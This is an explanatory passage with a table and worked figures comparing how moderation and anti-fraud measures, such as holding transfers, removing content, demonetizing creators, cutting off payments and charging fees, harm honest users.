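| Measure | Honest people affected | Typical harm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a bank transfer | The sender and recipient | A day's delay, occasionally a missed deadline | Yes, the bank releases the money |
| Flagging and removing content | The person who posted it | Lost audience, sometimes a false accusation | Usually, but the audience may have moved on |
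| Demonetizing a creator | The creator | Lost income | Fully only if the platform kept the money |
| Closing a store's card payments | Everyone who sells there | Lost income from lawful work | Slowly, once another company agrees to take payments |
| Charging everyone a fee | Everyone who uses the service | Usually a small cost, but it shuts some people out | The platform can refund those who paid, but doesn't know who stayed away |

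In the earlier example of a million uploads, the detector wrongly flagged 9,900, while a one-dollar fee would have cost honest users $990,000. The harm is equal if each wrong flag does $100 of damage. Losing a holiday video for a day probably does less, so the detector would be better for people who post such videos. The fee would be far better for a musician who loses an album's income to a wrong flag, or a student whose university treats the flag as proof of cheating.

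The platform could spend the $990,000 on reviewing appeals, though, so the fee's lasting damage is to people who can't pay it or decide it isn't worth paying.

Cutting off a store's payments can do more damage than either. Suppose 20 of a store's 2,000 sellers offer something illegal. If the other sellers earn $200 a month each and the store needs three months to find a new payment company, those sellers lose almost $1.2 million in total. Removing only the 20 sellers would avoid nearly all of that loss, but someone would have to identify them first.
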